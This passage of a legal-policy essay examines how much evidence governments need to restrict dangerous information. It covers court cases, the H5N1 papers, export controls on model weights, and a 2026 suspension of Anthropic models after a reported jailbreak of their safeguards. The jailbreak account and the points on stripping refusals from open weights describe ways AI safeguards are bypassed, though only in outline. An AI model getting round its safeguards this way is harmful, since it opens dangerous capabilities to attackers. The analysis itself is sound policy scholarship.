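The Humanitarian Law Project, an American human rights organisation, wanted to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party to resolve disputes peacefully through international law. It and other plaintiffs also hoped to advise the Tamil Tigers of Sri Lanka. The State Department had designated both groups as terrorist organisations, and a 1996 law made it a crime to give such groups "material support", including training and expert advice. The plaintiffs sued before anyone had prosecuted them.

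In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three against people who wanted to teach designated terrorist groups how to resolve disputes peacefully. The majority said that it was applying a demanding standard, under which the government had to justify its restriction. In practice, it accepted the government's judgment that even peaceful help may free a group's resources for violence and make the group look more legitimate. It did not require proof that these lessons would contribute to any attack. Justice Breyer, joined in dissent by two colleagues, wanted specific evidence "rather than general assertion", in the words of EBSCO's summary of the case.

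Mark and Scher think that *Holder* would help a government defend limits on open models. A dangerous model, like the training in *Holder*, gives violent people resources they would otherwise lack, and the Court let the government act without proof of an imminent attack. The comparison is useful, but in *Holder* the government knew who the attackers were. The two groups combined political work with terrorism, and some of their attacks had injured Americans. The Court took the government's word for the link between the help and the violence. A regulator who has only tested a model has evidence of what the help can do, but doesn't know who would use it.

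The majority in *Holder* also stressed that the law covered only support given to a group or coordinated with it. Anyone could still speak independently in a group's favour. A developer who publishes weights openly is not coordinating with terrorists, even if some of them download a copy.

In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that banned TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, gave up control. The justices assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, and they used intermediate scrutiny, the test that courts usually apply to content-neutral rules. The government feared that China could use the app to collect data on some 170 million Americans. TikTok replied that this was unlikely because China had better ways to gather intelligence. The Court gave "substantial deference" to the predictions of Congress and the president's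 officials, noting that lawmakers often have to anticipate events without complete evidence.

The government still bore the burden of proof, but it could meet much of that burden with a forecast. A general forecast about open models might not succeed in the same way. Congress had named the company, the app and the foreign government it was worried about, and the prediction concerned what that government might do with data the app already collected. The law also did not forbid any particular message. The Court based its decision on data collection, not on the separate fear that China would manipulate what Americans saw.

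### Why the courts reached such different answers

The subject of the speech is part of the explanation. The Saturday Press accused officials of corruption, and the Pentagon Papers showed how governments had led the country into a war. In both cases, the people trying to stop publication had something to gain besides public safety. Justice Douglas wrote that the First Amendment's main purpose was to stop governments from suppressing embarrassing information. A bomb design contains no embarrassing information, and Warren saw no reason why citizens needed it to debate nuclear policy.

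Courts have given instructions less protection than opinions in other settings too. In 1997, the federal appeals court for Maryland and neighbouring states let relatives of three murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. It held that *Brandenburg* did not protect detailed instructions intended to help criminals. But a murderer had followed that manual, and the publisher had conceded, for the sake of argument, that it meant to help criminals, which a company does not concede by releasing a general-purpose model.

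The subject of the speech cannot explain every outcome, because the government won in *Holder* even though lessons in peaceful negotiation are much further from violence than a weapon design is. The decisive fact was probably who would receive the help. The law targeted dealings with foreign organisations that officials had already listed, and judges tend to think the government knows more than they do about such matters. But a foreign connection does not guarantee deference, since the Pentagon Papers also concerned foreign affairs and the government lost. In that case, American newspapers were addressing the American public. An American developer who publishes weights would also be addressing that public, along with everyone else in the world.

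It also matters whether a legislature has acted. When the government sued the New York Times, it could not cite a law authorising the injunction. White gave this as one of his reasons, and Stewart said that if Congress passed a specific law, courts would have to decide whether it was constitutional and whether it applied to the facts. Warren called the Atomic Energy Act the most vital difference between his case and the New York Times case. Congress had also defined the danger in advance in *Holder* and *TikTok*. A statute forces officials to say beforehand what they may restrict. But a statute is not enough, and in *Near* the Court struck down Minnesota's as censorship because it suppressed a newspaper unless the publisher could satisfy a judge that what he printed was true and his motives were good.

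None of the three differences separates the cases perfectly. A government's position looks strongest when it has a precise statute, targets a technical capability and can point to a known adversary. A limit on open weights could easily meet the first two conditions, but the government would often have no known adversary to point to.

### A dangerous model with no known attacker

Suppose a company plans to publish Rowan, a hypothetical model, in three weeks. Government scientists have tested whether beginners can make a harmless virus by methods that would also work for a deadly one. With Rowan's refusals removed, 30 of 100 beginners succeed, compared with 5 of 100 in a group that has the internet and the best models already available. The police know of nobody who wants to use Rowan to hurt people. The government has therefore measured Rowan's capability and has good evidence of marginal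 risk, but it has not identified an attacker or documented any harm.

Without a statute to rely on, the attorney general will probably lose if he asks a judge to stop the release. Rowan could help someone cause a disaster, but the trial cannot establish that anyone surely will. Brennan would object even to a temporary order. *Brandenburg* would not help the government either, because the company isn't urging anybody to make a virus.

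A judge who reasoned like Warren might decide otherwise. The trial is arguably better evidence than he had, because it measures how many more people succeed, while his experts only estimated how much time a country might save. The step from knowledge to weapon may also be shorter, since a virus does not require the industry that a hydrogen bomb does. But Warren was enforcing a law that already covered the information. He also thought the magazine could still make its argument after deleting a few passages, and a company cannot remove Rowan's knowledge of virology that easily.

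The government would do better with a statute, such as one requiring a licence for any model that passes a defined threshold of biological assistance. Mark and Scher set out the procedural safeguards that courts have required of licences for speech. The standards must be clear, the decision must be prompt, the applicant must be able to go to court, and the government must bear the burden of justifying a refusal. The last two come from a 1965 case about film censorship. Brennan noted in the Pentagon Papers case that such rulings rest on obscenity not being protected speech, so the same procedure may not be enough for protected material. A court that considers the licence rule neutral about content may require less of it.

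If the court instead considers a biology threshold content-based, it will apply strict scrutiny, and the government must show that the restriction is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Preventing a man-made epidemic is clearly a compelling interest, so the dispute would be over the tailoring. The company could argue that a six-month delay, or access for vetted scientists only, would protect people nearly as well as a refusal. Mark and Scher stress that the tailoring does not have to be perfect, and they suggest modelling the tests on AI companies' own safety policies.

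The trial of Rowan would matter most here because it would let the government show that the rule applies to a model with an unusual and dangerous ability but not to most others. A general forecast could not show that. *Holder* and *TikTok* give the government some hope that a judge would accept its prediction that somebody will misuse the model. But the predictions in those cases were about known adversaries, and no decision discussed here has given the same deference to a prediction about an attacker whom nobody can describe.

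Under General Comment 34, the state could describe the threat from Rowan precisely, but it would find it harder to show an immediate connection between publication and that threat. A short delay would be easier to defend as proportionate than a permanent ban. A duty to run the trial and report the results would be easier still to defend, provided that the company may publish regardless of the results and the testing does not delay the release for long.

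Some of the proof, such as Rowan's laboratory advice, would be dangerous to publish in a court file. Judges can read such evidence in private, as they did with the Pentagon Papers, but White recognized that if the material stays sealed, other courts and publishers learn little from the decision about where the limit lies. A statute could reduce this problem by making the threshold and scoring method public while keeping the questions and answers secret.

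Suppose the police discover a small cult that is waiting to download Rowan. The government can now identify an attacker, which makes its case for an urgent order much stronger. But the police can also arrest the members, and the company can argue that this would restrict less speech. After the arrests, the specific threat is gone, but Rowan is as capable as before. A rule that requires an identified attacker therefore tends to allow a restraint only when the police have an alternative.

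## What proof was demanded before limiting dangerous biology papers?

In late 2011, governments faced a real case much like Rowan's. Two teams of virologists wanted to publish methods that might help someone start a pandemic, and nobody had identified a person who wanted to start one. An American advisory board asked the journals to leave the methods out, then changed its mind. The Dutch government made one of the teams apply for an export licence, which it granted.

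### Two bird flu papers

H5N1 is a bird flu that spreads quickly among poultry and sometimes infects people who handle the birds. By January 2012, laboratories had confirmed 577 human cases, 340 of them fatal, according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*. The virus did not pass easily from person to person, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, paid scientists to find out whether it might evolve to do so.

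Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group, based in Wisconsin and Tokyo, each made a form of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers use ferrets because their airways resemble ours. Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, he called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". He sent his paper to Science, and Kawaoka sent his to Nature.

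In October, the NIH asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that the board had no legal authority to stop or change the papers. In December, the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but omit the details needed to repeat the experiments. Its main reason was that the danger of deliberate misuse outweighed the benefits to science and public health, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. The board also worried about accidents in other laboratories, but gave this less weight at first.

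The evidence for the recommendation was uneven. The ferret experiments were good evidence about the virus and came close to measuring a capability. But virologists disagreed about whether the virus would spread as well, or cause as much illness, in people as in ferrets. They also disagreed about how deadly ordinary H5N1 was. The virologist Peter Palese thought the official fatality rate was too high because it left out people with mild or unnoticed infections, while two other researchers defended a range of 30 to 80 per cent.

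The board had even less evidence about readers. Nobody had tested whether an outsider could follow the method, so the members relied on their own expert judgement. Board member David Franz said he did not want to help amateurs or terrorists do great harm. An NIH statement referred to "those who would seek to do harm". Both statements describe types of attacker without identifying anyone.

The board had earlier reached the opposite conclusion about a deadlier virus. In 2005, according to *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* (Enemark, 2017), it reviewed two papers on the flu of 1918–19, which killed about 50 million people. Critics feared that terrorists would use the papers to rebuild the virus, but the board's members agreed that the journals should publish them. So a virus's record of killing millions was not enough for them to recommend withholding a paper about it. They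 asked how much publication would help attackers and doctors.

In January 2012, flu researchers agreed to suspend experiments of this kind for 60 days, but the moratorium lasted about a year. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* reports that 40 researchers backed it. They did not have to prove anything to anyone because they were limiting only their own work.

### The board changes its mind

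The World Health Organization (WHO) held a meeting on the two studies in Geneva in February 2012. The participants accepted that someone could misuse the results, but they recommended publishing both papers in full because H5N1 might cause a pandemic naturally and the findings could help health officials prepare. They considered giving the details only to people with a legitimate need, but concluded that this would take too long to set up. Fouchier and Kawaoka both took part, so the meeting was not an independent check on their work.

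The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. This time it recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and it voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's, subject to some clarifications. Charatsis infers in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process* that the researchers had revised little except some terminology and their account of why the work was valuable.

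The majority explained its position largely by pointing to benefits. Its members cited new evidence that knowing about particular mutations could improve international monitoring for dangerous strains, and they stressed that countries prepare for pandemics by sharing information freely. The director of the NIH had warned the board that withholding the methods might endanger a 2011 international agreement to share flu virus samples. Poorer countries supply many of those samples and expect to gain from the research.

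The six dissenters were less convinced of the benefits. They thought disease surveillance was too weak to catch a highly transmissible flu before it spread, so knowing the mutations would help little in practice. They also thought the revised paper could enable misuse in the near term. The two sides disagreed about how useful the paper was to health officials and to criminals, and neither relied on news of an actual plot.

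A compromise was hard to find. If the journals had published redacted papers and the authors had sent the omitted details to selected colleagues, those details would have come under American export controls, according to *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*. The authors would then have needed licences to share them with health officials abroad. The board therefore had to choose between full publication and a redaction that might hinder legitimate researchers.

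Nature published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012. Science published Fouchier's in June, after his own government had let him send it.

### A licence to send a manuscript

Many Dutch officials wanted to block Fouchier's paper but had no law designed for that, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). They turned to a 2009 European Union regulation on exporting dual-use goods and technology. It covers listed dangerous organisms, including H5N1, and the technical information needed to produce them. It also counts an email to someone outside the EU as an export, so emailing the paper to the journal Science, which has its offices in the United States, would qualify.

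On 7 March 2012, the Dutch government told parliament that nobody could transfer detailed information about the virus outside the EU without a licence. A deliberate violation carried a maximum penalty of six years in prison or a €78,000 fine. Fouchier first said he would publish without a licence. Ministers met international experts on 23 April. Fouchier applied under protest the next day and received the licence on 27 April. According to Enemark, this was the first time anyone in Europe had needed an export permit to submit a manuscript to an international journal.

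The government needed very little evidence to make Fouchier apply for a licence. The ministry said there was a risk that the virus and the research "could be used for the wrong purposes" (Medical Xpress, 2012), which is true of every item on the list. The minister weighed the risks of this particular paper against its benefits and the freedom to publish only later, when deciding whether to grant the licence. He cited the American board's new advice, among other things, but Enemark finds it unclear how he reached his conclusion.

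Fouchier's employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, went to court to establish that he had never needed a licence. It relied on two exemptions in the regulation. One is for basic scientific research, meaning work done mainly to learn fundamental principles and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". The other is for information already in the public domain. Fouchier argued that he had only wanted to understand how flu spreads between mammals, and that other scientists had already published all the methods he used.

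The district court in Haarlem rejected both arguments on 20 September 2013. It held that making the virus spread through the air was a practical goal, so the research was not basic. It accepted that the methods were known, but found that the team's choices had led to entirely new results, which were not in the public domain. It took a leading journal's willingness to publish the paper as a sign that the work was new. The court also held that researchers may not decide for themselves whether their work is basic, because if they did, the Netherlands could not keep its promise to the UN Security Council to prevent the spread of biological weapons.

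In Charatsis' account of the judgment, the court did not expressly rule on the burden of proof. Both sides agreed that the virus was on the list, so the ministry did not have to prove that. They disagreed about the exemptions, which the court read narrowly because it considered preventing the spread of weapons the regulation's main purpose. A narrow reading works much like a burden of proof on the researchers, since they lose in a doubtful case. The ministry argued that the papers contained information useful for making a weapon, but the court's reasoning, as Charatsis reports it, did not depend on who might make one.

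The court conceded that licensing could delay scientific work or limit access to it, but gave priority to monitoring sensitive information. When Fouchier's side objected that no other EU country would have demanded a licence, the judges dismissed this as hypothetical. So the researchers had to give evidence for their prediction about other governments, while the state could rely on the possibility that a stranger would misuse the work.

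In the summer of 2015, the appeal court in Amsterdam set aside the district court's ruling without deciding whether it was correct. Fouchier had received an unconditional licence, so winning would not have improved his position. He had lost only legal fees, and the court would not hear a case just because the answer might matter to later researchers. It held that the government should not have considered his formal objection and that the district court should not have taken the case.

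The 2013 judgment therefore has no legal force, but the licensing practice continued. The Dutch government told parliament that the appeal ruling left the export-control system in place. Koos van der Bruggen, who helped write the Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity, told Arms Control Law that most people thought scientists still had to apply for a licence. A researcher who wants a court to settle the matter would have to sue either before applying or after a refusal, and might wait years to publish.

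A list makes such a rule easy to apply, but it is a crude measure of danger. In 2013, Fouchier planned work on H7N9, another bird flu, which had infected 135 people in China that year and killed 43. He told CIDRAP News that the ruling did not affect those plans because H7N9 was not on the list (*Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*, 2013). The European Society for Virology estimated that Dutch scientists alone publish about 100 papers a year with information on listed organisms. Each of those papers might need a licence, though most presumably help nobody build a weapon.

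### Publish, classify or withhold the grant

The American government had adopted a more permissive general rule in 1985. President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (White House, 1985), covers federally funded fundamental research at universities and laboratories, which it defines as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Under the directive, the products of this research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security requires control, officials are supposed to classify the work.

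This definition is broader than the European one because it includes applied research, so Fouchier would not have lost under it merely because he had a practical goal. Classification also does not require officials to identify an attacker, but they must decide that the research is secret. Classifying research is of little use once the researcher has described the result at a conference.

*Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that the directive and its covering memorandum left the administration a loophole in the exemption. But the Defense Department reaffirmed the principle in a memorandum, which the AAU reproduces in *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*. Stanford University still took its definition of fundamental research from the directive in May 2025.

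The government has more influence over research as a funder than as a censor. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports that the White House issued a policy on dual-use research on 29 March 2012, the day the board reconvened. American health officials define "dual use research of concern" as work that scientists can reasonably expect to produce knowledge that someone could directly misapply to pose a significant threat. Under this standard, reviewers need an informed forecast about a particular project, which they can make before the experiment begins, when there is no manuscript to suppress.

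In May 2024, the White House science office combined the rules on dual-use research and on potential pandemic pathogens into a single policy. It kept the standard of reasonable anticipation and made researchers and their institutions responsible for the first assessment. On 5 May 2025, a day before that policy was to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order on the safety of biological research. He told officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. Until they had done so, they were to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful or transmissible.

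Both the policy and the suspension work mainly through grants, and officials do not have to name an attacker to apply either. A government needs much weaker evidence to refuse to fund an experiment than to stop a citizen from publishing one, because the scientist can still look for money elsewhere. Withholding grants would also work on a university laboratory that trains models with federal money, but not on a company such as Moonshot AI that pays for its own training.

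### Who should decide, and on what showing

The Haarlem court was surely right that researchers should not make the final decision on their own exemption. Fouchier had strong reasons to want his paper published. He also knew the issues, having sat on the advisory board for the Dutch biosecurity code of conduct. Van der Bruggen defended him on this point, saying that the code was meant to make scientists think and did not tell them which experiments were acceptable. But a code that leaves that judgment to each researcher does little to restrain one who believes his work is safe.

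The bioethicist Michael Selgelid argued in *A Tale of Two Studies* (2007) that scientists are badly placed to judge security risks alone, partly because they cannot see classified intelligence. He did not trust governments to decide alone either, since they may undervalue the benefits of open science. He and the philosopher Seumas Miller compared arrangements ranging from complete freedom for the individual scientist to complete government control, and rejected both extremes.

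The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences proposed an intermediate option, a permanent commission that scientists could consult at any stage of a project. The government rejected the proposal in October 2014 because it thought its own export-control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. According to van der Bruggen, the academy replied that dual use involves more than exports and that neither office is independent. Independence matters most when evidence is limited, because officials who can't measure the danger have to rely on judgement, which is hard for researchers to challenge.

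The virologist Michael Imperiale took the precautionary approach, arguing that when the risks are uncertain, researchers should have to make a convincing case that publication would add only an insignificant risk. Few could do so for a paper like Fouchier's, because researchers can show that a method is difficult but not that no one will ever master it.

Enemark objects that precaution suits irreversible damage, whereas a pandemic eventually ends and doctors can reduce its effects. This objection is weak because deaths are permanent and nobody can withdraw a method that thousands of people have read. His better point is that a government that refuses publication because a paper might in some way pose a risk also gives up whatever protection the research offers, and someone may die without that protection.

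Enemark prefers a test of proportionality that he takes from Johannes Rath. The state would have to show that a restriction helps at least somewhat to prevent misuse, and that a less intrusive measure would not be enough. It would not have to identify an attacker. In the H5N1 case, however, nobody had reliable figures for the chance of misuse or for the benefits, and Enemark says that officials could not weigh public health against national security on a single scale. The test would have ruled out a needlessly harsh measure, but the minister could not have used it to decide whether the danger justified any measure at all.

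Enemark proposes a permit to send the full paper to named recipients who need it. In March 2012 the Dutch ministers had considered full publication for a limited group, but Enemark thinks the EU regulation allowed them only to grant or refuse the licence. A targeted permit would suit the board's stated aim of keeping the methods available to legitimate researchers, but any recipient could forward the file.

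Requiring an identified attacker would also leave out the danger of accidents. Enemark cites an estimate by Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani that, over ten years, the chance that such work accidentally infects a scientist somewhere approaches 20 per cent. Each additional laboratory that repeats an experiment adds another chance for a virus to escape, even if everyone involved means well.

### Papers and weights

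Fouchier and two colleagues argued that their paper would not help a criminal because methods for making similar viruses had already been published. Enemark answers this argument about marginal risk much as Judge Warren did in the hydrogen bomb case, by pointing out that a good paper saves its reader the work of gathering scattered facts.

Someone who reads a paper still has to do the laboratory work. Enemark cites research on weapons programmes that found success depends heavily on how a team is organised and managed, which a paper can't provide. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, which examines the synthesis of horsepox virus, adds that a methods section usually describes the path the researchers took rather than giving step-by-step instructions, and mainly helps people with experience.

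Releasing weights may remove some of that protection. A model can gather the scattered facts on request, explain a step a reader has misunderstood and suggest why an attempt failed. In cybersecurity, it can also carry out the attack. In biology, people still have to do the physical work, and the trial by Hong and colleagues left it unclear how much a model helps beginners with that.

Dangerous material is also much easier to remove from a paper than from model weights. An editor can delete the methods and leave a finding that is still worth reading, even if other scientists can no longer check it properly. A developer cannot edit finished weights in the same way, and even if it kept such material out of the training data, people who download the weights may be able to train the model on it.

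Sharing with selected people works better for models than for papers, because a scientist who uses a model through an API has no file to forward. Staged access therefore avoids the main weakness of Enemark's permit, though it doesn't suit research that requires the weights.

Regulators can also get better evidence about a model than the American board had about Fouchier's paper. The board had to guess what a stranger could do with the paper. Testing this would have meant giving the methods to people outside the field and watching them try to make something dangerous, or designing a safer exercise that was close enough to be informative. Testers can put a model through many harmless exercises before its release and compare how people perform with and without it. A government that could order such a test therefore has less excuse for restricting a model on a general forecast. It is also less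 reasonable for a developer to complain that nobody has shown its model to be dangerous if it declined to run a test. These tests take time and money, though, and even a large one can be inconclusive.

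## How much evidence do export controls require?

Fouchier needed a licence because his virus was on a list, regardless of who would read his paper. Most export controls work this way. Officials define an item in technical terms and require exporters to get permission before sending it abroad, without needing evidence that a particular buyer is dangerous. In June 2026, the American government used export law to restrict two of Anthropic's AI models, based on evidence it did not publish.

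### Lists, licences and named buyers

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets the president regulate exports, mainly through the Commerce Department, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) by GAO, Congress's auditor. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security lists the items it controls on the Commerce Control List. In January 2025, the bureau tightened controls on high-parameter flow cytometers, laboratory machines that measure many properties of single cells, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The bureau did not have to accuse any laboratory of wrongdoing. Where the control applies, a cancer clinic and a weapons programme need the same licence, and officials distinguish between them only after one applies.

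The exporter then has to say who will receive the item and what they will do with it. The State, Defense and Energy departments also review applications. The regulations often set a presumption of denial, which the applicant must give officials a reason to overcome, or a presumption of approval, which officials need a reason to reject. These presumptions work like a burden of proof, and the government can shift it without learning anything new about a buyer. In January 2026, it moved some advanced chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, provided that exporters met conditions on security, testing and production.

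A company that disagrees with the decision can appeal within the department but has few ways to challenge it in court. Americans usually challenge an agency's evidence under the Administrative Procedure Act, but ECRA exempts export decisions from that law's provisions on court review. A company can still argue that the department exceeded the powers Congress gave it, but a judge can decide that without considering how dangerous the item is. It can also argue that the department violated the Constitution. This might force the government to defend its evidence, but only if the Constitution protects the item, for example as speech.

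Other export rules do depend on who the recipient is. The best known is the Entity List, a trade blacklist to which American officials considered adding Chinese AI laboratories. Under section 744.11 of the Export Administration Regulations, officials can add a company if they have reasonable cause to believe, based on "specific and articulable facts", that it has acted against American security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. This comes close to requiring an identified attacker, although the facts can show a risk without showing a plan.

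Exporters then have to watch for listed organisations using other names. Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, sold to a customer that the bureau described as an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, a listed organisation. The bureau alleged that Cadence had "reason to know" this. In 2025, Cadence pleaded guilty to exporting without a licence and faced penalties and forfeitures of $140 million.

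Some end-use rules apply to a kind of customer rather than a particular one. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to give companies based in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security can also require a licence by telling a company that there is an unacceptable risk of such use. The exporter would need the licence even if the customer were training a model to plan bus routes.

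Technology can also count as exported without leaving the country. If an engineer in California shows controlled designs to a colleague who is an Indian citizen without permanent residence in the United States, American law treats this as an export to India, known as a deemed export. The company needs whatever licence it would need to email the designs to India, even if it has every reason to trust the colleague.

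### Why publication ends the control

The regulations exclude most publicly available technology and software. Under section 734.7, unclassified information counts as published once its owner releases it to the public without restricting how people pass it on, for instance in a library or on an open website. The section also covers manuscripts that authors send to journals for publication, so an American virologist in Fouchier's position could probably have submitted his paper without an export licence.

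The exclusion makes practical sense because officials cannot keep foreign readers from information that anyone can look up. It also avoids a constitutional problem. A website reaches both Americans and foreigners, so requiring a licence before posting would restrict what Americans may tell one another.

The government has treated encryption software differently. The licence rule that Bernstein and Junger challenged covered source code posted online but not the same code printed in a book. Section 742.15 now lets people publish encryption source code without a licence, but if the code uses non-standard cryptography, they must email the government a copy or the web address. Officials can require the email without evidence of danger, but they cannot block publication.

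### A licence for weights, but not for open ones

In January 2025, in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency, the Bureau of Industry and Security put model weights on the export control list. Its rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), cited an intelligence assessment from the year before. The assessment said AI models "have the potential to" support military operations, cyberattacks and mass surveillance, and to help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction. Government experts expected these dangers to grow as models improved. The bureau treated this general forecast as enough to justify a worldwide licence requirement.

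The new entry, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The bureau called computing power "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance, according to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025). Such a threshold is easy to apply because a developer can calculate the number of operations without running any safety tests. But it doesn't measure what a model can do, so a huge model for forecasting the weather might need a licence while a small, efficient one for designing toxins might not.

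The rule also set different burdens for different countries. Officials would presume in favour of sending the weights to Britain or Japan and against sending them to Israel or Singapore, although American companies could store weights in Israel or Singapore at sufficiently secure sites. An Israeli hospital software firm would have faced a presumption of denial even if no one suspected it of wrongdoing.

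The rule exempted published weights, whatever their capability, because the bureau judged that the benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks for the time being. This exemption made little practical difference in January 2025, because one of the largest open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, had taken only about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, less than 40 per cent of the threshold. The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one. This second exemption reflected a judgement about marginal risk, since a hostile government has little reason to steal a closed model if it can download a better one.

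The exemption for published weights gave cautious developers an incentive to publish openly instead of granting staged access, even though staged access gives officials more control. A company could have posted the weights of a very capable model publicly without a licence, but it would have needed a licence or an exception to send them privately to one laboratory in Singapore.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. GAO concluded in May 2026 that the announcement was itself a rule, which the department had to submit to Congress. On 19 November 2026, the bureau formally rescinded most of the 2025 rule, including entry 4E091, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. That entry was the bureau's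 control on model weights, and it never applied to open ones.

### Eighteen days in June

In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted access to Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although the export control list had no entry for them. Both models are closed, so the dispute was about who could use them, not whether their weights could be published.

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to show advanced models to the government before release. Anthropic released its two models soon afterwards. On 12 June, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened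 Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, which relies on a Bloomberg report.

The limit applied only to foreign users, but Anthropic could not reliably tell them from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around Fable's safeguards. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that, according to the administration, Amazon had raised such concerns and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously.

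Lutnick cited two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets the bureau tell a company that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lawyers call such a notice an "is-informed" letter.

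Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) argues that both grounds stretched the existing rules. The bureau had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. A bill to give it power over remote access was still before Congress. The military-intelligence rule applies to particular countries, but Lutnick used it to restrict all foreigners, including Canadians.

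Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June. It asked the court to strike down the order, claiming among other things that the government had exceeded its powers under ECRA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026).

On 26 June, Lutnick let approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's foreign employees. He cited "significant progress" in talks with Anthropic but kept the power to change the list of approved organisations at any time. The restrictions on Fable 5 remained. The same day, OpenAI released its next model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had requested this.

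The department ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026), but in mid-July S&P Global (2026) described it as only partly reversed. There seems to be no reported ruling on the merits of Legion's lawsuit. If the directive ended a week after Legion sued, a judge may have had nothing left to strike down.

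### What the evidence amounted to

The government has twice cited an evaluation as evidence. Lutnick mentioned an evaluation of "diversion risks" in his second letter. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He declined to confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tested GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. He did not say what the evaluation had found.

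The only detailed public account of the jailbreak comes from Anthropic. The company saw a demonstration of the technique exposing a few known, minor software flaws. Someone had essentially asked Fable to read a particular codebase and fix what was wrong with it. Anthropic claimed that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find such flaws without any bypass, and that nobody had shown it a worrying jailbreak that led to a harmful result. It also said that it had tested the safeguards with the American government, AISI and others for thousands of hours over several weeks, and that no tester had found a method that broadly defeated them.

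Taken at face value, this is evidence of a measured capability, but that capability may be harmless. Fable was dangerous only if the underlying model could do serious damage and the bypass gave people access to that ability. There was good reason to believe the model could do serious damage. Mayer Brown's lawyers, who criticise the order, accept that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. Whether the bypass gave people access to those abilities was disputed, and the government published nothing to settle the question. It also did not explain why a bypass of Fable's safeguards justified suspending Mythos as well.

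Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 was an argument about marginal risk. But the company had an interest in calling the problem minor, and a demonstration on easy flaws does not prove that the bypass would fail on harder ones. An outside tester could have checked this comparison by giving the same difficult tasks to Fable, with the bypass, and to its competitors.

The government disclosed no evidence of an identified attacker. The rule it cited refers to military-intelligence users in named countries, but nobody reported that such an agency had used Fable or tried to. The government could answer that a foreign intelligence officer needs only a subscription to use Fable, so waiting to catch one would defeat the rule's purpose. That is a reasonable argument for controlling a model that gives real help with attacks, but applying it to Fable requires evidence that Fable gave such help.

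Four House members from both parties asked for this evidence on 18 June in a letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). They asked what facts and tests supported the alleged military-intelligence risk, and who had run the tests. They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether Anthropic had been given the facts and a chance to fix the problem first.

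### Letters that outsiders cannot check

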